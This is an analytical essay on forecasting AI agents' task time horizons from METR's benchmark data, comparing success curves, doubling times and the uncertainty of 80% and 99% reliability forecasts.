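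Success also depends more on task length in some fields than in others. On METR's tasks, the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time human time doubles. They rise faster on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and METR suspects that the benchmark's long problems are harder in ways other than length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the relation weakened as models improved, and the best models did little worse on longer questions than on shorter ones.

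Video is the extreme case. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If each minute of video had the same risk of error, Gemini would have got almost none of the second group right except by guessing. Kwa and Cheng checked whether irrelevant footage was the reason, using a benchmark that marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the data are consistent with no fall at all. They suspect that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video. Video length isn't the same as human time, since a viewer can skip through a video, but the example shows that a measure of length can rise a great deal without adding steps.

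### Measures that improve together

Newer models tend to do better at both puzzles and agent tasks, so a comparison over several years would almost certainly show D50 and T50 rising together. Rising together is a much weaker condition than a constant m. Suppose that D50 doubles every four months and T50 every seven. After 28 months, D50 has grown 128-fold and T50 16-fold, so m has risen eightfold. The models would still lie on a straight line in a log-log plot of T50 against D50, but its slope would be 4/7, whereas a constant m requires a slope of exactly 1.

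Even a slope of 1 could be a coincidence, because more training data, larger models and better training methods can improve several skills at once without giving them a common error rate. In METR's comparison, for example, software and computer-use horizons have grown at similar rates, although computer use lags far behind and many of its errors differ in kind. A more direct test would be to change a single model's per-step accuracy, for instance by limiting how much it can reason, and check whether its horizon changes by the same factor as its D50.

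Nguyen and Fithian estimated an overall ability score for each AI from its results across METR's tasks. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, with an R² of 0.996. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may be measuring general ability instead of a length in human time. Accuracy on deductions could depend on the same ability. It would then rise with the horizons even if a human minute contained no fixed number of inferences, and this shared rise could be mistaken for a conversion between steps and minutes.

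## How much do reliability forecasts depend on the choice of curve?

One can forecast agents' reliability by extending the trend in their time horizons, which avoids converting deduction steps into minutes. This requires a curve for how success falls with task length and a trend for how that curve moves with new models. The choice of curve hardly affects forecasts of the 50% horizon, but it can move forecasts of the 99% horizon by years.

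### Growth of the 50% horizon

Any curve that fits the middle of the data gives about the same 50% horizon. Barry's alternative curves for METR changed even the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of only about 1.5, or about ten weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. The growth rate changes even less. Suppose horizons seem to have grown 64-fold in two years, doubling every four months, but the latest one is 1.5 times too high. The true growth is then 43-fold, and the doubling time is 4.4 months.

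The doubling time depends more on which models are included than on the choice of curve. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted the results from the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and found 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet don't fit the same line. Moss warns that the interval is too narrow because the analysis treats human completion times as exact.

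The choice of curve matters for some weaker models. When Nguyen and Fithian used their flexible curve, some horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

Because halving a constant error rate roughly doubles the horizon, horizons can keep doubling even when per-step accuracy seems to have leveled off. Starting from a 50% horizon of one step, Sinha and colleagues calculate that the accuracy needed after n doublings is

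p = 2^(−1/2^n).

Doubling the horizon from one step to two requires per-step accuracy to rise from 50% to 70.7%. A horizon of 32 steps requires 97.9%, one of 1,024 steps requires 99.93%, and one of 2,048 steps requires 99.97%. Progress would appear to stop long before the last of these doublings on a chart of accuracy, but it would be almost a straight line on a logarithmic chart of the error rate. If horizons double every four months, the error rate has to fall eightfold in a year, for example from 1% to 0.125%.

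### How long 99% reliability takes to follow

If the success curve keeps its shape as agents improve, every horizon doubles at the same pace, and the 99% horizon follows the 50% horizon after a fixed delay:

delay = log₂(T50/T99) × doubling time.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. The table shows the delay for four curves, using the older doubling time of seven months and the recent one of about four months. The last column gives the 99% horizon of an agent whose 50% horizon is 12 hours, like Opus 4.6's.

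| Curve | T99 as a share of T50 | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 4 months per doubling | T99 when T50 is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1/69 | 3.6 years | 2.0 years | 10 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 1/99 | 3.9 years | 2.2 years | 7 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 1/110 | 4.0 years | 2.3 years | 7 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1/1,160 | 5.9 years | 3.4 years | 37 seconds |

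The two Weibull rows use the ends of the range of κ that Hamilton found for the strongest models, and their forecasts differ by a factor of ten. Uncertainty about κ therefore matters as much as the choice between a Weibull and a log-logistic curve.

For an agent to complete 99% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon would have to reach 69 hours under a constant hazard, 99 hours under the log-logistic curve and 1,160 hours under the Weibull with κ = 0.6. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach these lengths in 10, 12 and 26 months, respectively.

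In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord estimated that each additional nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, say) divides the horizon by ten and takes about two years to achieve. At the faster doubling time, each nine would take 13 months. With a κ of 0.6, each nine divides the horizon by 46 and takes 22 months, even at the faster doubling time.

After adopting Hamilton's analysis, Ord wrote that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. A factor of 20 shifts a forecast by 17 months at the faster doubling time and by 30 months at the slower one. Since the data don't favor either curve, Ord considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton reports both a tenfold and a hundredfold gap between the curves, but gives the success rate as 99.9% for both. The tenfold gap is probably for a 99% success rate, where a Weibull κ of 0.6 and a log-logistic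 β of 1 give a twelvefold gap.

A fixed delay also requires the shape parameter κ to stay the same. If κ rose from 0.6 to 0.7, the 99% horizon would become 2.7 times longer with no change in the 50% horizon. At four months per doubling, growth of that size takes almost six months.

Failures unrelated to task length could matter more than the choice of curve. Barry capped success at 99.5% in one of his fits, drawing on research suggesting that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. If even the shortest tasks fail 1 time in 200, the 99% horizon under the log-logistic curve is half as long as in the table. If they fail 1 time in 100, no task is short enough for 99% reliability, however long the 50% horizon becomes. The date of 99% reliability would then depend on when these failures become rarer, which can't be inferred from the trend in the 50% horizon.

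The choice of curve also affects forecasts of rare successes, which can be valuable when wrong answers are easy to detect. Under a constant hazard, an agent succeeds one time in ten on tasks 3.3 times as long as its 50% horizon. The multiple is 7.4 under the Weibull with κ = 0.6 and 9 under the log-logistic with β = 1. If the horizon doubles every four months, agents would therefore complete a tenth of month-long tasks 7, 12 or 13 months before they complete half of them, respectively.

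### Does the 80% horizon describe a random task?

Moss argues that even METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. In his statistical model, tasks of the same length vary in difficulty around an average, so the 80% horizon can be defined in two ways. What he calls the typical horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty. His marginal horizon is the length at which the agent's average chance over all tasks of that length is 80%.

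The marginal 80% horizon is shorter than the typical one. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, an easier task can raise that chance by at most 20 percentage points, but a harder one can lower it by up to 80. At 50%, the gains and losses balance, so the two horizons are equal. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR's estimate is 15 minutes. Moss considers the marginal horizon the one that matters in practice, because a user doesn't know in advance how hard a task will be.

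The next table gives Moss's average forecasts of when horizons will reach one month of human work. If ability follows a linear trend, horizons double at a steady pace. The other two trends allow growth to speed up.

| Trend in ability | 50% success | 80% success, typical | 80% success, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Power law | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
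| Quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |

Moss says that the choice of definition moves these dates by no more than about a year. That is roughly right for the two accelerating trends, but under the linear trend the difference is 20 months. Switching between the linear and quadratic trends also moves the date for 50% success by 10 months and the date for marginal 80% success by 21. All three trends fit the existing data about equally well, as does a fourth in which ability levels off and horizons almost never reach a month.

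METR researchers disputed the tenfold correction in comments on the post. METR fits its curve to every run, including those on unusually hard tasks, so the scatter in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. Moss accepted that he was wrong to call METR's horizons typical, but also doubted that they are marginal. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's model treats errors in experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty, and Moss agreed that this could explain the gap.

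The tenfold correction is therefore probably too large, but the disagreement shows how uncertain even 80% horizons are. Moss's marginal estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 5 minutes, an eighth of METR's 42, while the other model's estimates are roughly double METR's. The estimates span about a 16-fold range, equivalent to 16 months of progress at the recent pace.

### Four successes in a row

Someone who gives an agent the same job every week needs it to succeed repeatedly. Zhao, citing Merlet Echavarría's *The Reliability Gap* (2026), reports that the horizon for four successes in a row is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, the four-success horizon would reach a given task length about five months after the 50% horizon does.

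The delay would be longer if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. Each run would then need an 84% chance of success for four independent runs to have a 50% chance of all succeeding. Under the log-logistic curve with β = 1, requiring 84% instead of 50% would make the horizon 5.3 times shorter and the delay almost ten months. The actual delay is shorter because an agent that completes a task once will usually complete it again.

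A trial run is therefore more useful than the published horizon to someone with a particular task in mind. Suppose an agent whose curve has a β of 1 completes a task whose length equals its 50% horizon. If hazards are constant within tasks, its chance of completing the same task again is 67%. If hazards rise with a within-task shape k of 2, the chance is 83%.

Pranay Mahendrakar argues in *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026) that the trend in the 50% horizon barely depends on the hazard model, but every high-reliability forecast does. The delays to 99% reliability in these examples largely support this. But different hazards within tasks can produce the same average success curve, and therefore the same 99% horizon for a task chosen at random, while giving different predictions of whether an agent will repeat a success on a particular task. As Zhao reports, Mahendrakar recommends publishing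 how success rates vary between tasks over repeated attempts, which is the information needed to predict repeated success.

### Measuring horizons above 16 hours

No task in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite takes people longer than 30 hours. METR added its warning about readings above 16 hours in May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, METR can show that the agent's 50% horizon is long, but not how long it is.

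A few tasks can change a horizon estimate a lot. For Opus 4.6, METR found that leaving out the tasks it had made public reduced the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model had done especially well on the public RE-Bench tasks, which Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on. The reduction is larger than any reasonable change of curve would produce.

The 80% horizon stays within range for longer. Barry's shared-slope fit gives a T80/T50 ratio of 0.19, so the 80% horizon would reach 16 hours only when the 50% horizon reached 84 hours. At the recent pace, that would be almost ten months after the 50% horizon reached 16 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the horizons themselves, but METR still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

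In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated and in need of longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian suggest charting each new model's chance of success on tasks that take humans fixed amounts of time, between 15 seconds and 16 hours. This would show progress within the suite's range without extending a curve beyond it.

### How many easy tasks would settle the question?

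Such a chart could also help distinguish the curves. If the 50% horizon doubles three times in a year, the failure rate on short tasks should fall about eightfold under a constant hazard or a log-logistic curve with β = 1, but only 3.5-fold under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6.

Measuring low failure rates takes many tasks, however. Hamilton estimates that telling the Weibull and log-logistic curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. At that rate, 10,000 tasks produce one failure on average.

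Using somewhat harder tasks would reduce the number of tasks needed. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the log-logistic curve with β = 1 predicts that 1.0% of seven-minute tasks will fail. The Weibull curve with the same slope at the 50% point (κ = 0.72) predicts 2.5%. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting this difference requires about 470 tasks. The test would need about 6,700 tasks to distinguish the same log-logistic curve from a constant hazard, which predicts 0.7%.

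These would have to be separate tasks, since repeated runs on one task usually agree, and the whole Time Horizon 1.1 suite has only 228 tasks. They would also have to be almost free of faults. If mistakes made 1% of them impossible, the failure rate under the log-logistic curve would be about 2%, close to the Weibull's 2.5%. Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty barely rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, so the failure rate at seven minutes might not follow either curve.
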